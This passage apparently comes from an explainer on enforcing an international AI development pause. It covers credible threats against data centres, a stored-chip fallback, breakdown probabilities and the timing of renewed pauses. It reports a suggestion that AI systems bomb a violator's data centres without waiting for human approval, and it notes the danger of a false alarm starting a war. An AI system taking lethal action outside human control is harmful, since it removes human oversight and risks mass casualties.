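Forethought doubts that a government would carry out Plan A's threat to disable its rival's data centres. The government would expect to lose its own data centres in return, along with much of its economy, and even a few days of hesitation could be too long. As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb the data centres of a country that breaks the treaty, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could start a war, and it would contradict what Trump and Xi reportedly agreed about human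 control of military AI.

One Plan A co-author proposes a less drastic fallback. Each country would keep a smaller stock of chips in storage, roughly in proportion to its compute before the deal. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own data centres near the other's territory and switch to its stored chips. Governments should take the risk of collapse seriously, because another co-author estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years. If that risk is constant over time, the chance during a five-year pause is about 30%.

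Scheduled restarts reduce the need to catch every breakout. If Gan's pause lasted just under 12 months, the follower could cheat undetected and narrow the gap, but it could not overtake the leader before the restart. The countries could then renew the pause, but a second one would have to be shorter than 8.6 months to give the same protection, and a third shorter still. Before each renewal, inspectors would also have to confirm that neither country had been cheating, since a hidden head start would carry over into the next pause.
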